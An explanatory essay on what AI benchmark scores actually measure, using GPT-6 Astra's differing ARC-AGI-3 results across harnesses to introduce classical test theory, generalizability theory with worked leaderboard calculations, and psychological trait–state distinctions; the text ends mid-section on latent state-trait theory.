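# What an AI evaluation score describes: the model, the model in a context, or the model at a time

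## What an evaluation score could be a score of

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of tasks, grades its responses and publishes a score. People use the score to decide which model to deploy, or to argue that one laboratory is ahead of another. The score is usually reported with only the model's name, as in "model A scored 80%." Here, "model" means one fixed set of weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Weights can't answer questions on their own. Someone has to load them onto a server, write an instruction, wrap them in software that feeds them the task, and do all this on a particular day.

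In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with testing, the object of measurement is the thing a tester wants a score to describe and to tell apart from others of its kind. When what looks like the same model gets two different scores, the choice of object decides whether the difference counts as a finding or as measurement error.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for the model on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of turn-based environments, essentially small puzzle games, that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of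 the environments. The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on reaching the end. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, in tests with about 500 members of the public.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. A scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and control loop. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction,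 which condenses the older part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this might matter so much. OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were dropped too. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

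The two headline figures do not isolate the harness, because they also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published the whole grid:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
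| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness has no single effect on the score, because the gap between the two harnesses changes with effort. The gap is 35.9 points at max effort, 45.1 at high and 80.5 at low. Changing the effort makes a difference of up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but only about 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness. More effort didn't always help in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. At max effort, the Provider Adapter test scored higher than the Standard test and also cost less ($17,332 compared with $26,098).

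Readers who lost track of the harness made a wrong comparison almost immediately. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced the spread of a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The Next Web had printed that comparison itself at launch. On the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but using the same harness for both models removes 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison.

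### Three answers to "which number describes Astra?"

If a score describes the model itself, meaning the weights regardless of the software around them, it would support a claim that holds in any reasonable harness, such as "Astra is better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games". A company that plans to build its own software around Astra needs this kind of claim. Neither 62.7% nor 99.9% is enough for that purpose, and the gap between them counts as error, showing how far a single score can be from the model's general performance across harnesses.

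ARC Prize originally set out to measure the model itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the benchmark's launch that the official leaderboard allowed no custom-built scaffolding and gave every model the same system prompt, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not its engineers'. But even a common harness can affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so software that discards the reasoning may lower their scores more than a competitor's. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings open to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue",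 but thought this acceptable so long as testers report the settings and the cost.

A second answer is that the score describes the model in a context, such as Astra with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. This claim is narrower but more useful to some people, because a customer who calls Astra with those settings can expect nearly perfect play on games like these. On this reading both scores are correct because they describe different things, and the gap between them shows the effect of the memory features on Astra's performance. ARC Prize has moved towards this position. It treats one harness as a way to compare models under a shared interface and the other as a way to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own features, and it will label and report both. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and described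 those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The score might also describe the model at a time. The claim would be that the service answering to the name GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September 2026, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. This supports a historical record, and it leaves open what the same name would score in December. Such caution can look pedantic, but names do change their bearers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Anyone who went on quoting 75.7% for the o3 then on sale was quoting another object's score. (Psychologists have a related problem with people, when they ask whether a questionnaire has caught a lasting trait or a passing state.)

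Public rankings already differ in what they count as one model, mostly without comment. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins the results for several reasoning levels with a line, and its explanatory note treats them as one model. Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes, lists a model with its effort setting. When Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) entered Arena's front-end coding ranking in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon (High) dropped out, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly rankings. The same ranking had separate rows, two points apart, for "Qwen 3.8 Max" and "Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902)", in which "0902" is presumably a date.

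### The parts of an evaluation

Any score depends on at least eight things that could have been different. The most obvious is the model's weights. Sampling settings control how much randomness the software allows when it draws an answer from the weights, how long the answer can be and, in recent models, the reasoning effort. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a configuration file sets the model name, the reasoning level and the token limits (a token is a word or part of one). The score also depends on the prompt, which is the text of the instruction, and on the scaffold.

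An outside tester of a commercial model has no access to the weights. The tester sends requests to an endpoint, which is the provider's service address and a model name, and has to trust that the provider runs the same thing behind it each time. Testers can reduce the risk of an unnoticed change by requesting a dated version. The example configuration in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, for instance, is named "openai-gpt-5-4-2026-03-05".

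The tasks matter too, even within one benchmark. ARC Prize keeps a public set of games and a Semi-Private set, and it expects models to score higher on the Semi-Private set because the public games are harder. Different scoring rules can also give different numbers for identical play. If ARC-AGI-3 counted only finished games, a model that finished inefficiently would score as well as an efficient one. Some of these rules are details of the software. For example, ARC Prize's tool repeats the request when a model returns a structured answer in an invalid format, while a stricter tool could count a failure. Finally, the date matters mainly because any of the other parts may change with it.

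Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes an evaluation's results as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each task. The tester has to decide what counts as a subject. In tests of knowledge, it is usually a language model. In tests of agents, which act over many steps with tools, it is a model paired with a scaffold. If the tester labels these rows with the model's name alone, the "ability" estimated for the model partly belongs to the scaffold. Similarly, the chapter notes that the same model gets different scores on the same problems in the coding benchmark BigCodeBench depending on which of two prompt formats is used. Anyone interpreting a score therefore has to decide whether each part, such as the scaffold or the prompt, belongs to the object being measured or is a condition of measurement that may vary while the object stays the same.

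### True score, error and replication

The oldest formal account of measurement error in testing is classical test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on correlation in 1904. Its central equation is short:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The theory defines the true score as an expected value, the average score that the test-taker would get over infinitely many independent administrations of the test, rather than as something hidden inside the test-taker. The error is the observed score minus the true score, so it averages zero by definition.

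Across a group of test-takers, the theory then defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 90 and the errors a variance of 10, reliability is 0.9. Nobody can observe true scores, so testers have to estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to give the models two parallel tests, meaning that each model has the same true score on both tests and the observed scores have the same variance. The correlation between the two sets of observed scores then equals the reliability.

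All of this depends on what "administrations of the test" means, because that phrase defines replication. With a human examinee, it seems clear enough that the same person sits an equivalent paper on another day. With Astra, it is unclear whether a second test with the same weights and a different harness would be a replication or a test of something else. The equation cannot settle this, so someone must first specify what has to stay the same.

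ARC Prize's grid makes it possible to see how much hangs on this. Take the twelve scores, weight them equally, and treat the relevant average as a rough stand-in for the true score:

| What must stay the same | Estimated true score | Error in the 62.7% | Error in the 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 71.5% | −8.8 points | +28.4 points |
| Weights and harness | 44.7% (Standard), 98.3% (Provider Adapter) | +18.0 points | +1.6 points |
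| Weights, harness and effort | needs repeated runs | unknown | unknown |

The 62.7% is nine points too low in the first row and eighteen points too high in the second, though the test is the same. Equal weights are arbitrary. A serious average would weight the conditions according to the claim someone wants to make, and few customers would run Astra with no reasoning in a harness that discards its thoughts.

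The last row is empty because it requires several runs under identical settings. ARC Prize's testing policy provides for a single run and no averaging. That policy may not have applied here, since it also caps a run at $10,000 and every run in the Astra table cost more. Still, the published results contain only one score for each combination, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter column could be due to effort or to chance.

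A tester could also reduce the reported error to zero by defining the score narrowly. If the tester fixes the weights, the software, the prompt, the tasks and even the random numbers, each repetition in principle returns the same score. But that score would describe a single event and give little information about any other use of the model.

The same ambiguity arose when journalists asked OpenAI why some figures in its launch post had changed after publication. According to The Next Web, the company told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on checkpoint, scaffold and evaluation run. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, so changing it changes the model, while changing the scaffold changes only the context. Only variation between runs is noise on all three readings of what a score describes. Classical test theory can't separate these sources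 because it combines all error in a single term, E. Generalizability theory, which came later, divides the error by source.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a score would recur, and validity is whether it means what people claim it means. A test can do very well on reliability and badly on validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings hardly change when someone runs it twice. The problems came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models turn out to be the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores are reproducible, but they reflect memorised solutions rather than the ability to code, and more runs would only measure the memorisation more precisely. The chapter follows the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test alone, so the same score can support one interpretation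 but not another.

If ARC Prize repeated the Provider Adapter test of Astra many times and got 99.9% each time, the score would be highly reliable for that combination of model and software. It would not show that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize declines to draw that conclusion because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Astra's 62.7% score is a fair basis for comparing it with other models under a shared interface, but a poor predictor of how it will perform for a customer who switches on its memory features.

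## Object of measurement, facets and error

Generalizability theory has a separate term for each condition of measurement and for each combination of conditions. An evaluator first has to name the object of measurement. With enough data, the evaluator can then estimate how much of the spread in a set of scores comes from the scaffold, how much from the choice of tasks and how much from chance.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963, according to Shavelson and Webb's review *Generalizability Theory* (1981). Most researchers date the theory from *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), a book by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, although the research behind it took place mainly in the 1960s, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020). Several of the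 AI studies below cite Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001). The theory is still used regularly in educational testing, and the field's current handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), treats it as one of three main frameworks for reliability.

### Universe scores and the two kinds of error

Cronbach and his co-authors observed that people who use a test score rarely care about the particular questions, tester or moment. Some of those conditions could change, they wrote, "without making the score any less acceptable to the decision maker". The universe of generalization is the set of all conditions that a user would accept in this way, and an object's universe score is the average score it would get over that whole universe. The universe score serves the same purpose as the true score in classical theory, but one object can have many universe scores because users differ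 in what they would accept as a substitute.

A facet is a set of similar conditions, such as scaffolds, tasks, raters or occasions. The object of measurement is not a facet, because the evaluator wants to find differences between objects.

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the rest with an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. Every person writes an essay on every topic, and every rater marks every essay, which makes this a crossed design. Smith can then write each mark as a sum:

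mark = overall average + person + topic + rater + person-by-topic + person-by-rater + topic-by-rater + residual

The residual contains the three-way interaction and anything else that Smith did not record. The theory assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Brennan gives the variances as 0.25 for persons, 0.06 for topics, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for person-by-topic, 0.04 for person-by-rater, zero for topic-by-rater and 0.12 for the residual.

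The topic variance of 0.06 means that some topics are harder than others for all candidates. If all the candidates write on the same topics, a hard topic lowers every mark equally and doesn't change the ranking. The person-by-topic variance of 0.15 is a bigger problem because it means that a topic suits some candidates better than others, so the candidates would have ranked differently on another topic.

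Smith therefore needs two kinds of error. Relative error is whatever could change a person's standing compared with the others, and it consists of the interactions that involve persons, plus the residual. Absolute error is the whole difference between a person's observed score and universe score, so it also includes the difficulty of the topics and the severity of the raters. Each kind has its own coefficient:

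generalizability coefficient = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + absolute error variance)

The generalizability coefficient is Eρ² = σ²(τ) / (σ²(τ) + σ²(δ)), and the dependability coefficient is Φ = σ²(τ) / (σ²(τ) + σ²(Δ)). An admissions office needs the generalizability coefficient if it takes the best fifty candidates, and the dependability coefficient if it admits everyone who scores above a fixed mark.

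Averaging over several conditions shrinks the error. If Smith uses three topics and two raters, she divides every part that involves topics by three, every part that involves raters by two, and every part that involves both by six. The relative error variance is then 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the absolute error variance is 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34 = 0.74 and the dependability coefficient is 0.25/0.37 = 0.68.

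Writers on AI do not always distinguish generalizability coefficients from dependability coefficients. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, calls its measure a generalizability coefficient but counts item difficulty as error, which makes it a dependability coefficient in Brennan's terms.

### Fixed and random facets

Smith's calculation treats topics and raters as random facets, meaning that her three topics stand for many others she might have used. Brennan then introduces Sam Jones, who has the same data but would use the same three topics every time, which makes topics a fixed facet. A person who is good at those three topics will be good at them in every repetition, so the person-by-topic variance, 0.05 after averaging, becomes part of the universe-score variance. The generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.30/0.34 = 0.88. Jones's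 measurements are no more accurate than Smith's, and his coefficient doesn't cover how people would write on other topics.

In 1965, the psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed out a weakness in treating facets as random. Experts choose test questions, and hardly anyone draws them at random from all possible questions, so she argued that every facet should count as fixed. Shavelson and Webb reply with exchangeability, an idea they take from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A facet can count as random if the conditions in the study could be exchanged with conditions outside it. Nobody samples scaffolds at random either, but an evaluator can still treat them as random if the scaffolds in the study are no more special than the ones left out. Deciding whether this is true requires judgement about the scaffolds and can't be reduced to a formula.

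### Two kinds of study

In a generalizability study, or G study, the investigator collects scores under many combinations of conditions and estimates how much variance comes from each source. The investigator then uses those estimates in a decision study, or D study, to project how reliable a different test design would be, before running it.

A D study can correct a common overestimate of how much a longer test improves reliability. Suppose Smith doubles the number of topics from three to six. The standard classical formula for a test of double length predicts that her reliability will rise from 0.74 to 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82. The formula halves all of the error, including the part that comes from raters, even though Smith still has only two raters.

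With human subjects, adding topics or raters takes more of people's time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that with language models, the numbers of items, prompt variants and repeated runs all depend on how many requests the evaluator can pay for. An evaluator can therefore sample one facet less and another more within a single budget, and the paper recommends a small pilot study to find where most of the variance lies.

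### A worked example with models and scaffolds

On an imaginary leaderboard, several models attempt the same tasks inside one or more scaffolds, and each attempt succeeds or fails. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides the formulas and also applies them to real agent leaderboards. The variances here are invented.

The calculation uses log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of success is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is 0, a 73% chance is 1 and an 88% chance is 2. On this scale an improvement can be the same size for a weak model as for a strong one, whereas percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. The residual variance of 3.3 is fixed at π²/3, the variance of the logistic distribution, rather than estimated. This is the standard way to represent the chance involved when a probability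 turns into a pass or a fail. Leaderboards seldom run the same combination of model, scaffold and task more than once, so the three-way interaction can't be separated from this chance variation.

The table lists each variance, how much of it remains after averaging over one scaffold and 100 tasks, and where it enters the calculation.

| Source of variance | Variance | After averaging | When the object is the model | When the object is the system |
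|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.40 | 0.400 | universe score | universe score |
| Scaffold | 0.10 | 0.100 | absolute error only | universe score |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.30 | 0.300 | relative and absolute error | universe score |
| Task | 3.0 | 0.030 | absolute error only | absolute error only |
| Model-by-task | 2.0 | 0.020 | relative and absolute error | relative and absolute error |
| Scaffold-by-task | 1.0 | 0.010 | absolute error only | relative and absolute error |
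| Residual | 3.3 | 0.033 | relative and absolute error | relative and absolute error |

Suppose first that the evaluator wants to rank models, and runs all of them in the same scaffold. The scaffold may be a good or a bad one, but it raises or lowers every model alike, so its own variance drops out of the ranking. The difficulty of the tasks drops out for the same reason, and so does the scaffold-by-task variance, since a task that is awkward in this scaffold is awkward for every model. What is left is:

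generalizability for models = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.020 + 0.033) = 0.40 / 0.753 = 0.53

Now suppose that the evaluator wants to rank systems, each of them a particular model in a particular scaffold, on the same 100 tasks. A good scaffold is now a real advantage of the system that has it, and so is a good match between model and scaffold. The universe-score variance is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.80. The scaffold-by-task variance becomes relative error, because the systems have different scaffolds and a different choice of tasks would favour different ones:

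generalizability for systems = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.033) = 0.80 / 0.863 = 0.93

The model-by-scaffold variance of 0.30 accounts for most of the gap between 0.53 and 0.93. A model might be average in most scaffolds but excellent in one that keeps its earlier reasoning. A customer who buys the model with that scaffold will get the excellent performance, so the advantage is part of what the score should report. A customer who plans to put the model into different software will lose the advantage, and the high score would be misleading, just as a lucky choice of essay topic would mislead Mary Smith. The formula counts the advantage as error only for the second customer, who is asking about the model rather than the model with that scaffold.

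Hardy and colleagues note that the coefficient equals the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores, so it can be converted into the probability of ranking a pair correctly. If the effects are normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.53 means that the leaderboard puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two randomly chosen systems and a coefficient of 0.93, the figure is about 91%.

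If the level of the score matters, for example because a company will only deploy a model above some threshold, all the remaining parts count as error:

dependability for models = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.030 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.033) = 0.40 / 0.893 = 0.45

The same calculation for systems gives 0.80 / 0.893 = 0.90. The denominator is 0.893 in both cases because it includes every source of variance. The calculations differ only in which variance is assigned to the object of measurement and which to error.

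The figure of 0.53 also depends on all the models sharing a scaffold. On many leaderboards, each developer uses its own. The scaffold variance and the scaffold-by-task variance then no longer cancel when models are compared, and the generalizability coefficient for models falls to 0.40 / 0.863 = 0.46.

An evaluator who is unhappy with 0.53 will probably think of adding tasks. But more tasks only reduce the parts of the error that involve tasks, and those are already small. With an unlimited number of tasks and one scaffold, the coefficient is:

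0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57

The model-by-scaffold variance stays at 0.30 however many tasks the evaluator buys. Adding scaffolds works much better. If every model attempts the same 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds, that is still 100 attempts per model. The model-by-scaffold variance falls to 0.30/4 = 0.075, the model-by-task variance rises to 2.0/25 = 0.080 because there are fewer tasks, and the residual is 3.3/100 = 0.033 as before:

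0.40 / (0.40 + 0.075 + 0.080 + 0.033) = 0.40 / 0.588 = 0.68

The evaluator can raise the coefficient further by giving each scaffold its own 25 tasks, as long as the pairings of scaffold and task are the same for every model. This design uses 100 different tasks, so the model-by-task variance is back at 0.020 and the coefficient is 0.76. All these designs use the same number of attempts.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the variances, which is difficult enough that Shavelson and Webb call it the Achilles heel of the theory. In simulations they review, stable estimates of the variance between the conditions of a facet needed at least eight conditions of each facet, which is more scaffolds than most evaluators will try. The variance between objects is also hard to estimate precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks that use language models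 as judges, notes that its error variance has tens of thousands of degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), while the variance between systems has only one fewer than the number of systems. A coefficient of 0.53 from a real leaderboard should therefore come with a wide interval.

### Any facet can be the object

Psychologists usually want to tell people apart, so persons are the object of measurement in most of their studies. Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal argued in 1976 that the mathematics does not require this. Shavelson and Webb describe their principle of symmetry, which says that an investigator can choose any facet of a design as the object of study and apply the same operations to it. For example, a school researcher might want to compare test questions instead of pupils. Differences between pupils, which an exam usually measures, then become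 a source of error.

The same applies to the imaginary leaderboard. Suppose its owner wants to know which tasks are hardest and has results for 20 models in one scaffold. The task variance of 3.0 is now the universe-score variance. The model variance of 0.40 drops out because a strong model does better on every task. Relative error is the sum of the model-by-task variance divided by 20, the whole scaffold-by-task variance, and the residual divided by 20, so the coefficient is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.10 + 1.0 + 0.165) = 0.70. If two models differed in which task was harder for them, an evaluator using these models to rank tasks would treat the difference as noise.

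Language models are often in this position. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the objects are 30 people who took a writing test, and seven AI raters have the role of Mary Smith's human raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* criticizes earlier applications of the theory to language models for taking the item as the object, and so addressing the quality of annotation rather than the validity of a benchmark. That criticism is fair if the goal is to compare systems, but the quality of annotation may be the right question for a researcher who uses language models to label data.

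It isn't always obvious which object a study has chosen, and one example is an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out a procedure for sending the same question to a language model several times and counting the brands in each answer. The general formula for its reliability is:

G = prompt / (prompt + prompt-by-run / runs + prompt-by-model / models + residual / (runs × models))

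Each word stands for a variance or a number of conditions. Here the prompts are the object of measurement, and the models contribute to the error. A high G would mean that some prompts reliably produce more brand names than others, whichever model answers. If one model names more brands for running shoes than for hotels and another does the reverse, the disagreement lowers G.

Żatuchin's published estimates use a different object, the combination of a model and a question, and come from a simpler analysis in which the only error is variation between runs. In one dataset, three models answered 250 questions five times each. On a logarithmic scale, the variance between combinations was 0.414 and the variance between runs was 0.080, so the coefficient for five runs is 0.414 / (0.414 + 0.080/5) = 0.96. Differences between models now count toward the universe score instead of the error, as the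 model-by-scaffold variance did on the leaderboard. The 0.96 is therefore good evidence that five runs are enough to tell these combinations apart, but no evidence that a question would get a similar count from a fourth model.

A second result from the same audit shows that the coefficient depends heavily on which objects are in the study. When the prompts were five versions of one question about gifts, all put to Google's Gemini, the coefficient for five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The runs were no noisier than before, with a variance of 0.082, but the five versions drew almost the same number of brands (a variance of 0.006), so there was very little difference between them to measure. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the first version mistakenly reported results from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose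 product uses the method, and all five of the reanalysed studies came from his research group.

Hardy and Kim's *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) has a more unusual object of measurement, which they call misalignment error. They gave 16 language models transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and used several styles of prompt to have them rate the teaching on seven items, such as the handling of pupils' mistakes. They then compared each rating with a statistical estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned that year. Misalignment error is the squared difference between the two, after both are put on a common scale. Despite its name, it is the quantity they set out to measure, not the error in measuring it.

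Hardy and Kim's object of measurement is the item–observation pair, meaning one rating item applied to one stretch of lesson. They treat the language model and the prompt as part of the measuring instrument. This lets them find out where language models in general go wrong, and how many models and prompts a study needs to locate those places reliably. They found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the misalignment error, and that models tended to share their mistakes. A school looking for the best model to rate its lessons would instead make the model the object of measurement, because it would need to know only the differences between models, which Hardy and Kim average over. The 15% suggests that the school would not gain much from comparing models.

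### Defining error away

If the object of measurement can change so freely, measurement error may not exist apart from somebody's purposes. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam faced this problem early on. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965), they worked out several types of universe score for a single measurement with two facets, each type with its own set of variances. Michael Kane, a theorist of test validity, drew the general conclusion that the interpretation of a score defines its errors. On his view, a difference between two scores is an error only when someone interprets the scores in a way that implies they should have agreed. The gap between Astra's two headline results, for example, is an error only under a claim meant to hold in any harness.

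One objection is that this lets evaluators reclassify error as part of what they are measuring. In the imaginary leaderboard, the coefficient for ranking models in one scaffold was 0.53. If the evaluator declares the scaffold a fixed facet, the model-by-scaffold variance counts as universe-score variance, and the coefficient rises to (0.40 + 0.30) / 0.753 = 0.93 without the evaluator running any more tasks. Companies that sell models have a motive to make this change and not disclose it.

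It can also happen by accident. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a language model that marks other models' answers and always returns the same mark for the same input. If a researcher measures this judge's reliability by running it again, the result is a perfect 1.000, but only because the software is deterministic. Anyone who deploys the judge has to word its marking instructions, and a different wording might have produced different marks. The paper therefore proposes varying the wording instead. In its simulations, using three wordings recovered the variance due to wording on average, even for a deterministic judge, although three are too few for a precise figure.

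If an investigator fixes every facet, the error is zero by definition. Brennan calls this nonsensical because no measurement is that precise, and he requires at least one facet to vary.

For the milder cases, he answers that a narrower universe supports only narrower claims. Jones's 0.88 looks better than Smith's 0.74, but Jones can't say anything about other topics. The evaluator with the 0.93 may say that one model beats another in this scaffold, but has no grounds to say that it would win in a customer's. A broader claim has to include the error that the narrower universe left out.

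I find no flaw in this as logic, but it protects readers only if they know which claim they are getting.

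## Traits, states and the person at a time

Generalizability theory can treat the occasion of a test as one more facet, like the topic of an essay. This makes sense if the object being measured stays the same across occasions. But someone who fills in an anxiety questionnaire on a quiet Sunday and again an hour before surgery may get two very different scores, and both can be accurate, because the person was more anxious the second time. Psychologists therefore separate traits from states. A trait is an attribute that its bearer keeps across situations and occasions, while a state is one that its bearer has in a particular situation at a particular time.

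### Two scales for anxiety

The best-known test of this kind is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which the psychologist Charles Spielberger and his colleagues published in 1970. It has two scales of twenty statements each. On the state scale, people rate how strongly each statement describes how they feel right now. On the trait scale, they rate how often each statement describes how they feel in general.

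State anxiety may last for minutes or hours, while trait anxiety may last for years. A coming operation explains why a patient is tense this morning, but tension in most weeks of the year comes from the patient's temperament or past experience. State anxiety also depends on the situation in a way that trait anxiety doesn't. Spielberger thought of trait anxiety as a proneness to become anxious more easily or more intensely than other people, so a person high in it can still be calm at times. States and traits are closely connected, and Horstmann and Ziegler, in work announced by the European Journal of Personality, define a personality state as the momentary manifestation of a trait.

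A state should change with the situation, so a low correlation between two sessions is not necessarily a fault in a state scale. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis*, which examines a screening questionnaire for obsessive-compulsive disorder, notes that a measure of something that depends strongly on the situation can be perfectly reliable without a high correlation between sessions.

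Asking people to report a trait or a state does not guarantee that they will do so. *(In)effectiveness of frame‐Inducing rating instructions in State‐Trait research* analysed repeated ratings of negative affect (unpleasant feelings in general) and found that the instructions shifted people's perspective by only about 5% to 15%. The ratings reflected a good deal of both trait and state. Spielberger's scales, which the study did not use, rely on the same kind of instruction. To find out how much of a score reflects a trait, an investigator has to compare scores from several occasions.

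### The person–situation debate

When Spielberger's inventory appeared, psychologists were already arguing about whether people have broad, stable traits. Walter Mischel had started the argument with *Personality and Assessment* (1968), in which he reviewed decades of research and found that behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in another poorly. A child who cheated on a classroom test was only slightly more likely than other children to be dishonest elsewhere. The correlations seldom exceeded 0.30, so behaviour in one situation usually accounted for no more than about 9% of the variance in the other (0.30² = 0.09).

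Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, much as a single question is a poor test of what a student knows. He had people record their feelings and actions every day for several weeks. One day predicted another badly, but averages over many days agreed well with each other. The arithmetic is the same as for a longer test. If two single occasions correlate at 0.30, then two averages over ten occasions each should correlate at:

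10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 0.81

Mischel and Philip Peake studied conscientiousness among college students and argued in 1982 that averaging mainly reveals how consistently people act when the same situation recurs. A student who was punctual for lectures one month was punctual the next, but this was little help in predicting whether the student kept a tidy room. Epstein's method can make a score very stable over time, but the score may not predict behaviour in a situation he did not sample.

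William Fleeson (2001) suggested a way to keep both findings. He asked people several times a day how they were acting at that moment. Over a couple of weeks, most of them were outgoing at some times and withdrawn at others, as Mischel would have expected, but each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of states, with a centre and spread characteristic of the person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variance in Fleeson's data.

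Two people can also have the same average and react to opposite things. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) described personality as a set of if-then profiles, drawing on observations of children at a summer camp. One child becomes aggressive if other children tease him, but not if an adult warns him, and another child does the reverse. Their total numbers of outbursts over the summer are similar. In generalizability theory, the profile is a recurring person-by-situation interaction. An investigator who only wants the children's average aggression has to treat this interaction as error, like the model-by-scaffold variance in a ranking of models.

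### Latent state-trait theory

The psychologist Rolf Steyer and his colleagues turned the distinction into a measurement model, latent state-trait theory, in a series of articles that included influential ones in 1992 and 1999. "Latent" means not directly observable. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* (Heo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions in their current form.

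Start with one person's score in one situation. Imagine that the person could answer again and again in exactly that situation, with no memory of the earlier answers. The average of these imagined scores is the person's latent state, and the error is the difference between the actual score and that average. Then imagine averaging the person's scores over all the situations the person might be in. That gives the latent trait. The state residual is the latent state minus the latent trait, so it is positive if the situation raises the person's score and negative if it lowers it. Putting the parts together gives:

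score = trait + state residual + error

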